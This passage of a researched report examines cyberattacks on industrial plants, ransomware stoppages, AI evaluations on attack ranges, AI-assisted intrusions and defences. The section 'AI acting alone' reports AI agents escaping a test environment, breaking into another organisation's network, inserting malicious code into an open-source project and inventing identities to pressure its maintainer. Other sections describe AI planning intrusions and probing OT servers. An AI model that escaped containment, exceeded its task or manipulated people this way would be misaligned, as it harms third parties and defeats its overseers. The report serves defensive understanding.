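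Where the duration is known, the physical effect was much shorter than the preparation. The Lviv outage lasted longest, at nearly two days, and the attackers had gained access nine months earlier. People on site ended most of the interruptions by ordinary means, such as closing a breaker, running a pump or reloading a program. A plant would lose much of this protection if nobody were on site or if its machines were too fast or complicated to run by hand.

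Stuxnet and the attack on the German steelworks are the two cases where accounts of heavy or lasting damage have some support from official sources. Both involved equipment that is easily damaged when it departs from normal operation. A centrifuge spins close to its mechanical limits, and a blast furnace can't cool down quickly. Most machines in a clothing or furniture factory are less easily damaged, so a similar attack there would probably just stop production.

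None of these attackers operated a plant to make a product, or repurposed one. Stuxnet and the altered program in the FBI's advisory came closest, because both processes kept running with the intruder's changes in place. But in both cases, the attackers changed a few values in an operation they could not have kept running without the owner, whose equipment and existing programs carried out the production. At Natanz, the owner's staff also supplied material and replaced broken machines.

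The absence of such a case is only moderate evidence that hostile operation is infeasible, and better evidence that nobody has found it worth the effort. Attackers who want to frighten a population or slow a weapons programme have no reason to make good steel, and a thief can more easily steal finished goods.

### Attacks missing from the record

Some attacks never enter the public record because the victims don't realise they were attacked. At the small Polish plant, maintenance was under way and the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake. The company reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. At Rabigh, two months passed between the first shutdown and the one that exposed the intruders.

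Recovery can also destroy evidence. The Polish staff reset their controllers to get the plant running again, which erased the logs. This was sensible with 50,000 people relying on the heat, but an owner who does the same after an unexplained stop may never learn the cause. Dragos found that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an operating problem should lead to a cyber investigation. That figure comes from organisations it worked with, and plants that never hire a security company may do worse.

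Even attacks that the owner recognises can stay secret. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* reports that only four of the 30 or more affected communities had been publicly confirmed, and that the state withheld the names of the others during its investigation. According to The Record, CERT Polska recommends reporting unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents, which goes further than European Union reporting rules.

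Factories can keep an attack private more easily than utilities can. If a town loses heat or water, thousands of people know within hours, whereas a manufacturer that scraps a spoiled batch may tell only its insurer. Four cases in the table involve plants that make a material product (enriched uranium, steel or petrochemicals), and six involve utilities and other public services. Suppose half of all attacks on utilities become public, but only one in 20 attacks on factories does. The six utility cases would then represent 12 actual attacks, and the four factory cases would represent 80. Both rates are invented, but they show that the table can't establish which type of plant intruders attack more often.

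The table probably omits many stops and disturbances but only a few cases of severe damage. A short stop with an innocent explanation is easy to overlook, and so is a slight change in quality. A destroyed furnace is harder to hide, although its owner can stay anonymous. The least likely omission is an intruder secretly running a factory for its own purposes, since someone would have to supply the materials, collect the goods and keep the staff from asking questions for weeks.

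Counting every reported attack would also make the record less accurate, because hacktivists claim effects that never happened and frightened officials may suspect an attack when the cause is an ordinary fault.

### Intruders who map control loops

The newest warning is about preparation for future attacks. Dragos (2026) reports that several groups have moved from finding individual devices to mapping whole control loops. An intruder with such a map could better predict where a command would have a physical effect.

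Dragos describes three groups whose activity differs considerably:

| Dragos' name for the group | What it did | What that could help with |
|---|---|---|
| KAMACITE | Scanned operator screens, motor drives, meters and mobile gateways in the US from March to July 2025 | Finding devices that may belong to the same loop |
| VOLTZITE | Took configuration and alarm data and looked for conditions that would shut a process down | Stopping a plant |
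| AZURITE | Took network diagrams, alarm data and process information | Understanding a plant before a later attack |

KAMACITE's scans are the weakest evidence of process knowledge. A scan can show that a screen and a motor drive have neighbouring network addresses, but not what the motor turns or how the product responds. The scans are more worrying because Dragos holds KAMACITE and a partner group responsible for the Ukrainian power outages of 2015 and 2016. VOLTZITE got further towards understanding the process because it worked with files from inside its victims' networks. An intruder who knows which conditions shut a process down could use that knowledge to cause a shutdown, or to avoid one during a longer disturbance.

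Dragos sells industrial security, so its report is partly marketing, but it also draws on its staff's own investigations of intrusions. Outsiders can't check most of the underlying data. The US agencies' warning about the mapping of Siemens controllers, summarised in Drives & Controls' *Cyberattackers are using AI to find vulnerable Siemens PLCs, US warns* (2026), gives the report some independent support.

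Neither source shows that an intruder has a complete working model of an American plant. The maps would be most useful for the kinds of attack already in the table, since they identify the devices to stop and the alarms to avoid. An intruder would need more information to run the plant.

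## Cyberattacks that stopped factories through their business systems

Attacks that change a physical process are rare, but attacks on business IT regularly stop factories. Most of these use ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a company's files so that the attackers can sell it the key. Many groups also copy data first and threaten to publish it. According to Dragos' *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q2 2026* (2026), ransomware disrupts industrial sites mainly through the loss of office systems, planning software and the servers that run them, rather than manipulated controllers.

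### Why a line stops when its controllers still work

If the planning system at the lemonade plant failed, the PLCs could keep filling bottles, but no lorry would leave without orders and delivery notes. At 20,000 bottles an hour, a warehouse with room for another 480,000 would be full after 24 hours, and the line would have to stop.

Fresh food producers have less time to recover from an attack before shortages begin. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q1 2026* (2026) describes an attack in January 2026 that knocked out the office computers and accounting system of the Vladimir Bread Factory, a Russian bakery company. The bakeries kept working at full capacity, but some shops ran short because staff had to process orders and shipments by hand.

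Other losses stop production more directly. A PLC usually holds the recipe for its current job, but the recipe for the next one may be on an encrypted server. Food needs a label with the right date and batch code. The Australian chicken processor Hazeldenes could not fill some orders in February 2026 because it could not package its products, and it did not confirm a return to regular production until 30 March. Car plants keep few parts in stock and tell suppliers which seat to send next, so they can run out within hours if those messages stop. A drug maker may be unable to sell a perfect batch because the quality records are missing.

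Owners also shut down their own factories after finding an intruder in their business IT. They often can't tell whether the intruder has reached the plants too, and disconnecting everything keeps ransomware from spreading. Shutting down is often sensible, but one intrusion can then stop plants the attackers never reached.

### Norsk Hydro's return to manual work

Ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro early on 19 March 2019. Meyer (2019) reported in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’* that the company switched that day to manual operations "as far as possible". The attack affected the whole global organisation, but Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* says that four of its five business areas kept production close to normal, with a lot of extra work.

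The fifth, Extruded Solutions, presses heated aluminium through shaped openings to make parts for cars and buildings. Two days after the attack it was running at about half its normal capacity, according to Norsk Hydro (2019). By 5 April three of its units had returned to around 90% and the fourth, Building Systems, to around 75%, according to Claims Journal (2019). Hydro therefore did not stop or restart on a single date.

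Running a plant like this manually mostly means handling information that computers normally handle. The presses still run, but staff have to find out what each customer ordered, enter the settings and record the results. The smelters probably coped better because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, whereas an extrusion plant changes shapes, alloys and lengths from one order to the next.

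Hydro estimated that the first full week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in Extruded Solutions, and that the total was around 800 million (a little over $90 million at the time). More than half of the total therefore came outside that week, although output was recovering. Suppliers probably lost little, since most of the company kept running and still needed deliveries. Hydro's staff checked every computer and server, and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups.

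### Jaguar Land Rover's five weeks without cars

The British car maker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had a much longer stoppage. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident*, published on 2 September 2025, says the company had shut down its own systems to limit the effects of an attack. Production stopped at Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton in England, and CIR Magazine's *Cyber attack halts production at Jaguar Land Rover* reports that the incident also affected operations in Slovakia, Brazil and India. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack* reports that JLR had no way to isolate individual plants or functions, so most had to shut down together. JLR has not disclosed whether the attackers used ransomware or only destroyed data.

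The company restored business systems before factories. By 25 September it had more computing capacity for invoices, and its parts warehouse for dealers was returning to full operation. Manufacturing restarted from 8 October, beginning with engines, batteries, pressed panels, the body and paint shops at Solihull, and the centre that supplies parts to the other plants (JLR, 2025). The assembly lines in Slovakia and Solihull were to follow the same week, and Halewood later. Output returned to normal in mid-November, about eleven weeks after the stoppage began.

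JLR's suppliers had no such control over the timing. The attack affected nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands of smaller firms further down the supply chain. One supplier reportedly dismissed 40 people, almost half its staff. JLR paid outstanding invoices through a manual system, then introduced a £500 million financing scheme that paid qualifying suppliers up to 120 days sooner than usual. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR so that the company could support its suppliers.

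JLR (2025) reports £196 million in costs directly related to the attack for July to September. Excluding those costs, the company lost £485 million, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. American tariffs and the end of older Jaguar models also contributed to that change, so the accounts give only a rough idea of how much the company lost because of the attack.

The most quoted estimate of the JLR attack's total cost comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that measures the cost of cyber incidents. It estimates that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 British organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains that the CMC uses six measures, including lost business, incident response, IT rebuilding and supply chain losses.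 More than half of the total falls on JLR.

Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025) notes that the CMC worked from public data on finances, sales and suppliers, without confirmed operational data from JLR. Its range therefore probably understates the uncertainty. The CMC said the cost could be higher if the attack had significantly affected OT, and its estimate excludes any ransom. The insurance industry, which sells cover against such losses, funds the CMC, but the CMC's figure is still the best available because nobody else has published a comparably detailed estimate of the whole cost.

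### What a day of stoppage cost

The CMC estimated that the stoppage cost JLR's British factories £108 million a week. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), from a trade body for car dealers, explains that this covers fixed costs and missed profits on about 5,000 cars. The cost per car is then about £21,600, and the cost per day is:

£108 million ÷ 7 = £15.4 million

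Other starting points give very different results:

| Basis | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| CMC, JLR's British factories (£108 million a week) | £15 million |
| Other analysts, JLR (£50 million a week) | £7 million |
| CMC, whole UK (£1.9 billion over 37 days) | £51 million |

The £50 million figure comes from analysts cited in a Reuters report by Pearson. The last row assigns the whole cost, including losses during the slow restart, to the days from 1 September to 7 October. Using the CMC's full range, that row's daily cost is £43 to £57 million. All three rows use calendar days and assume that every day of the stoppage cost the same. The first days may cost less, while dealers still have cars to sell, and later days more, as suppliers run out of cash.

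The figure of £15 million a day also holds only if JLR never makes up the lost production. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’* reports that extra shifts could raise output to 120% of its previous level for three months. Over 13 weeks, that would replace 2.6 of the five lost weeks. If JLR sold all those cars and the extra shifts cost nothing, the loss would fall from £540 million to about £260 million, or £7 million a day. The accounts show little sign of this recovery. JLR (2026) reports that revenue from January to March was still 11% lower than a year earlier, though tariffs and the end of the old Jaguar models again explain part of the drop.

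### Asahi's factories and its order system

The Japanese drinks company Asahi restarted its factories much sooner than its order system. Asahi Group's *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) says that systems failed at about 7 a.m. on 29 September 2025, and that the company disconnected its network four hours later. Ransomware had encrypted files on many servers and some PCs. The attackers had been inside the network for about ten days, according to a later company report quoted in BeverageDaily's *Asahi profit dips after Japan cyberattack, Europe weather woes* (2026).

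The damage was limited to systems managed in Japan, where Asahi could not process orders or ship normally. AP reported that two days after the attack, employees made some emergency shipments by entering the data by hand. Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (2025) reports that production resumed at six domestic factories in the week after the attack, while bars, restaurants and shops ran low on Asahi drinks. Asahi's malt and can suppliers probably lost far less business than JLR's suppliers, because brewing resumed so soon.

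Asahi spent about two months containing the ransomware and restoring systems. It planned to resume computerised ordering in early December and return deliveries to normal by February, more than four months after the attack. In October, sales at its three main domestic businesses were 10% to 40% lower than a year earlier. The group Qilin claimed responsibility, and Asahi had paid no ransom by early December.

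Counting only the time that production lines were idle would put Asahi's stoppage at about a week and miss most of the disruption. Full-speed production is therefore a poor sign that the company has recovered.

### Larger cases in 2026

The largest case of 2026 by number of plants began on 6 December, when the South Korean battery maker LG Energy Solution detected an attack and shut down its networks. All 15 of its plants stopped. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* that seven had restarted by the next day, and Lee (2026) reported in *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories* that 13 had restarted by the morning of 8 December.

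The company said the malicious software had never been activated, and its investigation had so far found no evidence that the attackers had controlled any factory. Production had stopped only because of the precautionary shutdown. A securities firm estimated that three days with all 15 plants idle could disrupt up to 314.5 billion won ($238 million) of revenue. The actual loss should be smaller because most plants restarted sooner, and delayed revenue isn't the same as lost profit. If the shutdown prevented the ransomware from running, it may have been worth two days without batteries, given that JLR's stoppage lasted five weeks.

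The American medical equipment maker Stryker took longer to recover from an attack on 11 March. The attackers wiped thousands of devices, and MedTech Dive reports that ordering, shipping and manufacturing were down until the first week of April. Handala, the Iran-linked group that claimed responsibility, said it had wiped around 200,000 systems. The attackers probably wanted to cause disruption, since destroying data brings in no ransom.

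Fairlife, a dairy company owned by Coca-Cola, suspended production in July after a ransomware attack. The intruders also gained access to "production-related systems", according to a company filing cited in TechRadar's *Coca-Cola shuts down Fairlife dairy production lines following ransomware attack* (2026). That phrase could mean production management software or something closer to the machines, so this case is less clearly limited to business IT. Coca-Cola later said that most production at the four American plants had resumed and that existing stock had kept shops largely supplied.

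### What the ransomware counts include

Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups that targeted industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 in 2024. They affected about 3,300 organisations, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers. Dragos's announcement gives the yearly increase as both 49% and 64%. The 49% figure may describe groups rather than victims, since the number of groups grew by that much.

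The count continued to rise in 2026, with 1,020 incidents in the first quarter and 1,140 in the second. Manufacturing accounted for 747 of the second-quarter incidents, or 65%, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs don’t need control system access to disrupt industrial production* (2026).

These quarterly figures come from public disclosures and from leak sites, where ransomware groups name their victims to pressure them. They therefore include some companies that deny serious harm, and they miss victims who paid before their names appeared. An entry doesn't mean a factory stopped. The French parts maker LISI, for example, confirmed an attack in which Qilin stole a small amount of data, but said it did not affect operations.

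Other organisations get much lower numbers. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of a Russian antivirus company, lists only incidents that victims have publicly confirmed, and found 131 in the first quarter of 2026. Dragos's count for that quarter is nearly eight times as high, even though Kaspersky's list also covers attacks without ransomware. The security company Intel 471 recorded 1,379 ransomware and data-extortion cases in manufacturing from January to October, about 138 a month, whereas Dragos's second-quarter figure averages 249 a month. Each company's counts are useful for following trends in its own data, but none of them measures how many production lines stopped or for how long.

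Some attacks reported as affecting only business IT probably reached OT as well. Dragos says that companies often label an incident "IT only" even though it affected engineers' computers or operator screens, because those run Windows and look like office equipment.

### What a stop gives the attacker

The group that claimed the JLR attack had also claimed attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. JLR has not confirmed who was responsible, but if the claim is true, the same people disrupted supermarkets and car plants without having to learn how either worked. Nobody outside these groups knows what an attack costs them, but since there are so many groups, the cost is probably low compared with what victims may pay, and far below the cost of the years of preparation behind Stuxnet.

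On the scale of six kinds of remote control, these attackers stopped production, and those who copied recipes or process files also observed it, but none came closer to operating a line. Encryption makes the orders, recipes and stock records unusable until someone decrypts them, and wiping destroys them. When the owner disconnects the network, the attackers usually lose access too. To make cars at Solihull, an intruder would have had to keep all those systems working and give JLR no reason to shut them down.

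JLR's recovery gives an idea of how much more that would take. The company had the passwords, drawings, staff and suppliers' phone numbers, but still needed five weeks to restart its factories and about five more to reach normal output.

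## What AI systems have done against industrial controls

In 2026 attackers began using AI to find industrial equipment and write software to attack it, and researchers tested in laboratories whether AI could carry out whole attacks. The laboratory results are so far much more dramatic than the real events. In the two best-documented real cases, a person started the operation and used AI for much of the technical work. In most of the tests, researchers gave the AI a goal and it worked through the steps by itself. AI has also pursued actions that nobody asked for, but none of the known incidents involved factories.

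### The Cooling Tower tests

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people test attacks and defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses two to measure how far an AI model gets without help. One imitates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to complete, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. AI models completed the office network first, even though it has more steps.

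In April 2026 AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. It completed the office range in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck on the business IT part of Cooling Tower, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

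In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that this version completed the office range in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement came from an update to an existing model, so anyone tracking only new releases could have missed it. This appears to be AISI's latest published result on Cooling Tower, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

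With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), provided nobody reacts to the failures.

AISI's ranges have no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, and the builders made sure that a route to the goal exists. A real plant may have no such route, or may have one that depends on a weakness AISI did not think to include. Failed attempts are also riskier at a plant, where unexpected network traffic can disrupt old equipment and alert the staff.

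### Booz Allen's robot arm

In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that AI models had met every objective in eight scenarios in its isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The models started from a compromised device at the edge of the network, reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, and changed their approach when blocked. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達*, reports that the laboratory imitated a factory and that the AI moved a robot arm.

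Real equipment moved in this test, unlike in a purely simulated range. But an arm moves whenever its controller accepts a valid command, so this is evidence that an AI system could disturb a production line and perhaps stop one. Getting the same arm to put a part in the right place 600 times an hour is much harder.

The perfect score also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If the models tried each scenario once, a true success rate of 69% would produce eight successes out of eight about one time in 20. If they had several tries at each, the success rate per try could be even lower.

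Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises monitoring and testing services for industrial systems, and ExecutiveBiz reports that the company launched a product designed to mislead AI attackers alongside an earlier report on them. This interest makes it more important to know how the company chose the scenarios and set up the laboratory, since both affect how hard the task was, though it is no reason to doubt that the arm moved.

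The 16 minutes matter even if the laboratory was an easy target, because an intruder that fast would finish before a technician called in from home could arrive. At the small Polish heat plant, by contrast, the intruders spent eleven days in the network before they stopped anything, which would have given an attentive owner time to find them.

### Forescout's destroyed controller

Forescout, the security company that studied OT network segments, has published the most detailed account of a person and an AI attacking a real PLC together. Forescout already had a way to run its own code on one PLC through a known software flaw. In its September 2026 experiment, it set out to adapt that method to a similar PLC from the same maker, using two Claude models from early 2026.

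The AI soon crashed the second PLC, but getting the device to run chosen code was much harder. The AI followed false leads, analysed unrelated parts of the software and several times ran out of room to keep track of its work. The researchers switched to a stronger model, showed it where to look and helped it interpret what it found. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of work, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI fees. This excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' own time.

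After the AI had solved the central problem, it produced two working variants within 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for a more ambitious program that would stay on the PLC and accept commands from outside. One of the AI's attempts destroyed the PLC.

Forescout concedes that without AI, the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply, and would not have lost the PLC. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI helps experts with this kind of work today. It is somewhat better evidence that AI will help them in the future, because the models were already several months old and better ones should speed up the slowest part.

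Destroying the controller might suit an attacker who wanted to stop the line, particularly if the owner had no spare, but an attacker who wanted to run the line would have lost the machine they needed. An AI that occasionally makes destructive mistakes is therefore much more useful for stopping production than for operating it.

Attackers also have easier ways in. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the Iranian-affiliated group that has disrupted American PLCs since March did not need to exploit a software flaw. An attack like Forescout's is worthwhile mainly when a controller refuses commands from unknown senders, or when the attacker wants deeper control than ordinary commands allow.

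### Attack plans that nobody carried out

Planning an attack is a separate skill from carrying it out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a set objective. The models made 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan, or 252 each if Frenos divided them equally.

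| Models tested by Frenos | Complete plans |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% of attempts |
| Three that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Surprisingly, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, beat three models that Frenos placed at the frontier. Those three may have refused many of the requests, as their makers train them to do, in which case their scores reflect refusals as well as skill. Outsiders can't check this because Frenos has not named the models.

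A plan that is complete on paper can also fail in practice if the drawings show a valve in the wrong place. On the other hand, Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said the team had used a fairly simple setup, and that better supporting software could have raised the scores.

Contests have a similar weakness, because every problem in them has a solution. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI placed in the top ten against human teams in an industrial security contest, at a cost of €1.44. The low cost is impressive, but the figure comes from the AI's maker.

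The table compares the main tests, including the experiment on real PLCs by Zhou and colleagues.

| Test | Result | Human help | What made it easier than a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | None during the attempt | Access supplied; no defenders |
| Booz Allen | Every objective in eight scenarios | Unclear | Network edge already compromised |
| Forescout | One attack adapted, one PLC destroyed | Steady expert guidance | Working attack on a similar PLC supplied |
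| Frenos | Complete plans in about 90% of attempts, best three models | Target information supplied | Nobody carried out the plans |
| Zhou and colleagues | Harmful state sustained in 75 of 240 runs | Process description supplied | Simulated process; no operators |

All five tests concern observing, stopping, disturbing or damaging a system. None required the AI to manufacture anything, so even perfect scores would not show whether an AI could run someone else's production line.

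### The water utility in Monterrey

The first well-documented attempt to reach OT with the help of a commercial AI model took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, mostly scripts that AI had written.

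According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the intrusion, wrote the software for it and revised that software whenever something failed. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main program was 17,000 lines long but used only publicly known methods. AI added speed, reducing days or weeks of work to hours.

In January the attacker, already inside the utility's business IT, had Claude survey the network. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the plant, recognised it as a way towards the operational technology (OT) and rated it a valuable target. The attacker had not asked about OT and showed no real knowledge of it. Claude then studied the product's documentation and ran a large automated attempt to guess the server's password, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had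 entered the OT network.

At that point, a password that wasn't on Claude's list protected the utility. That is a weak defence, but the AI still had several barriers to pass before it could affect the water. The server could monitor and control equipment, and a correct guess might have let the attacker observe the plant immediately. To alter the supply deliberately, the attacker would have needed to understand the plant's pumps and tanks.

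The case fits poorly with CSET's prediction that machine learning would mainly help attackers who were already skilled. This attacker reached the entry point to an industrial system without having set out to find one. Many intruders in business IT networks must have come across similar servers without recognizing them, and an AI that identifies these servers could turn some ordinary data thefts into attempted attacks on OT.

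Dragos also writes that it does not currently see AI attacking OT on its own, and that current models provide no new industrial attack methods. This assessment is more credible because Dragos sells protection against such attacks and has little reason to play them down. But it is based on what Dragos had observed by spring 2026, which is only part of what had happened.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

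The attackers who have been mapping Siemens controllers in the United States targeted industrial equipment from the start. According to the August advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, their AI-written scripts use public information and pass as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targets include manufacturing, chemical and food plants, and some of the controller types listed handle safety functions.

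In August the activity still looked like preparation, and the advisory does not describe the attackers stopping or damaging any plant. It reports some writes to the controllers' memory but gives several possible reasons for them, including simple tests of what the scripts can do.

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to develop working scripts. The Monterrey case supports the claim about time. But the Siemens scripts depend on exposed controllers with known flaws or weak passwords, and a competent programmer could have written something similar before AI. AI probably increases the number of people who can attack such controllers more than it improves what the most skilled attackers can do.

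Attackers use AI to write other software too. Help Net Security describes several groups whose malware was partly written by AI, including one that targeted Russian defence companies. It also reports a more speculative concern from Kaspersky, which thinks industrial firms are asking public AI models for help with OT problems and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. For that to happen, the models would have to learn from those conversations and then pass on details specific enough to be useful.

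### AI acting alone

People chose to attack in both Monterrey, where a person decided to rob the government and AI helped, and on Cooling Tower, where researchers told the model to attack. An AI that goes beyond its instructions raises a different problem, because there may be no one looking for an attacker.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models. An AI model found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. The same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models and found agents acting outside the exercise. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source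 project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Both incidents began in tests, and neither involved industrial controls. But they make it harder to dismiss the possibility that an AI could enter an OT network without an attacker's instructions, for example because a server there held something useful for its task. Once inside, the AI would still have to learn how the industrial process works.

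Forescout considers a simpler accident more likely in the near term, in which an agent with permission to work on a physical system takes a wrong action and breaks something, as happened to Forescout's own PLC. Owners who already let AI agents write or load control programs face that risk even without an intruder.

### Missing defenders and the pace of improvement

An attack that succeeds on a test range with no defenders may fail at a plant where someone is watching. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of completing all seven steps of an attack when nobody interferes, and defenders have a 20% chance of catching and stopping it at each step. Its chance of finishing falls to about 6% (0.3 × 0.8⁷). The table also includes a more capable AI and a less attentive plant.

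| Chance of success with no defenders | If defenders stop 20% of attempts at each step | If they stop 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 21% |
| 90% | 19% | 63% |

The percentages are invented and treat each step as independent, but they show that avoiding detection can matter as much as skill, which is what the tests measured. A model that has never been penalized for setting off alarms may set off many, but it may also be able to avoid them when told to. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin, whom Sabin quotes, says AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts.

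Many plants also don't monitor their OT networks properly, which makes them similar to the Cooling Tower range, where there are no defenders. The lack of defenders isn't a serious flaw in the test for a small factory where a press operator would be the first to notice an attack, but it is for a refinery with a staffed security centre.

The pace of improvement is the strongest reason not to rely on the tests' limits. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is 5.9-fold a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, could manage tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert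 more than eight hours, in every attempt.

AISI timed people on only about a third of the tasks behind those figures and used experts' estimates for the rest, and few of the tasks are long. The tasks are also self-contained problems in finding and exploiting software flaws, so they measure progress in reaching a controller better than progress in handling the industrial process it controls. Even so, a model went from failing Cooling Tower to completing it between one month's test and the next. The obstacle had been ordinary IT work, where progress is fastest.

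Capabilities also spread to models that no company supervises. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the office range in 1 of 10 attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview first did so, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average it reached step 17 of 32, well behind the best American models, which reached 28.5. The evaluation did not include Cooling Tower. If the same delay applied there, an open-weight model could complete it by about September 2026, though one earlier case is a weak basis for a forecast.

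AISI is now building ranges with active defences, and results from those will be worth more than another success on an undefended one.

### AI in defence of OT

Defenders can run the same kind of attack on a copy of their own plant. In summer 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude recreate attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. That speed makes it practical to attack the model, change a defence and attack again to see whether the change worked.

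In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied failed, and Claude got past the obstacle with another known technique. This is useful in a rehearsal because real attackers also adapt. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used, is several generations old, so a defender today could expect more from the exercise with a newer model. Anthropic sells the model, but the laboratory made the estimate.

AI can also respond during an attack. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that learned from 14 days of network traffic. It reads six counts of data packets and decides whether to reboot a live process after an intrusion. Responding quickly matters because an attack may take 16 minutes, but a mistaken reboot stops production just as an attacker might. If such an agent made a decision every minute and wrongly chose to reboot once in 1,000 decisions, the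 plant would restart unnecessarily more than once a day.

Owners can reduce that danger by deciding before an attack which actions software may take by itself. Forescout recommends this, along with limits on each action and a way to reverse it. Software could block an unfamiliar connection to the bottling line by itself, since that is easy to undo. A person should probably decide whether to halt a blast furnace, which is harder to reverse, even if that delays the response by several minutes.

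Booz Allen launched a product called Guile with its earlier report. Guile plants false clues across a network to lead an attacking AI away from real equipment, and records how the AI behaves. The idea is plausible because decoys already fool people who scan the internet for controllers, but the company has an interest in recommending its own product.

The specialists in Alspach expect AI to help both attackers and defenders. In factories, attackers may benefit first because they can use a newly discovered flaw the same day, while an owner who finds it just as quickly may have to wait months for a maintenance stop to fix it. AI speeds up the search for flaws but doesn't shorten that wait. Defenders can benefit soonest from using AI in monitoring, rehearsals and changes to network access, which don't require stopping the line.

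## Safeguards that limit what software can make machines do

An owner can restrict what software does to a plant without knowing whether that software is malicious, faulty or working from bad data. The protections below are in roughly the order an owner with little money would apply them, from cheap groundwork to recovery. If a plant's process could kill people, its owner should check the safety system first.

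Much of the advice on connections comes from *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries. The document sets goals rather than minimum requirements.

### Listing the equipment and closing its connections

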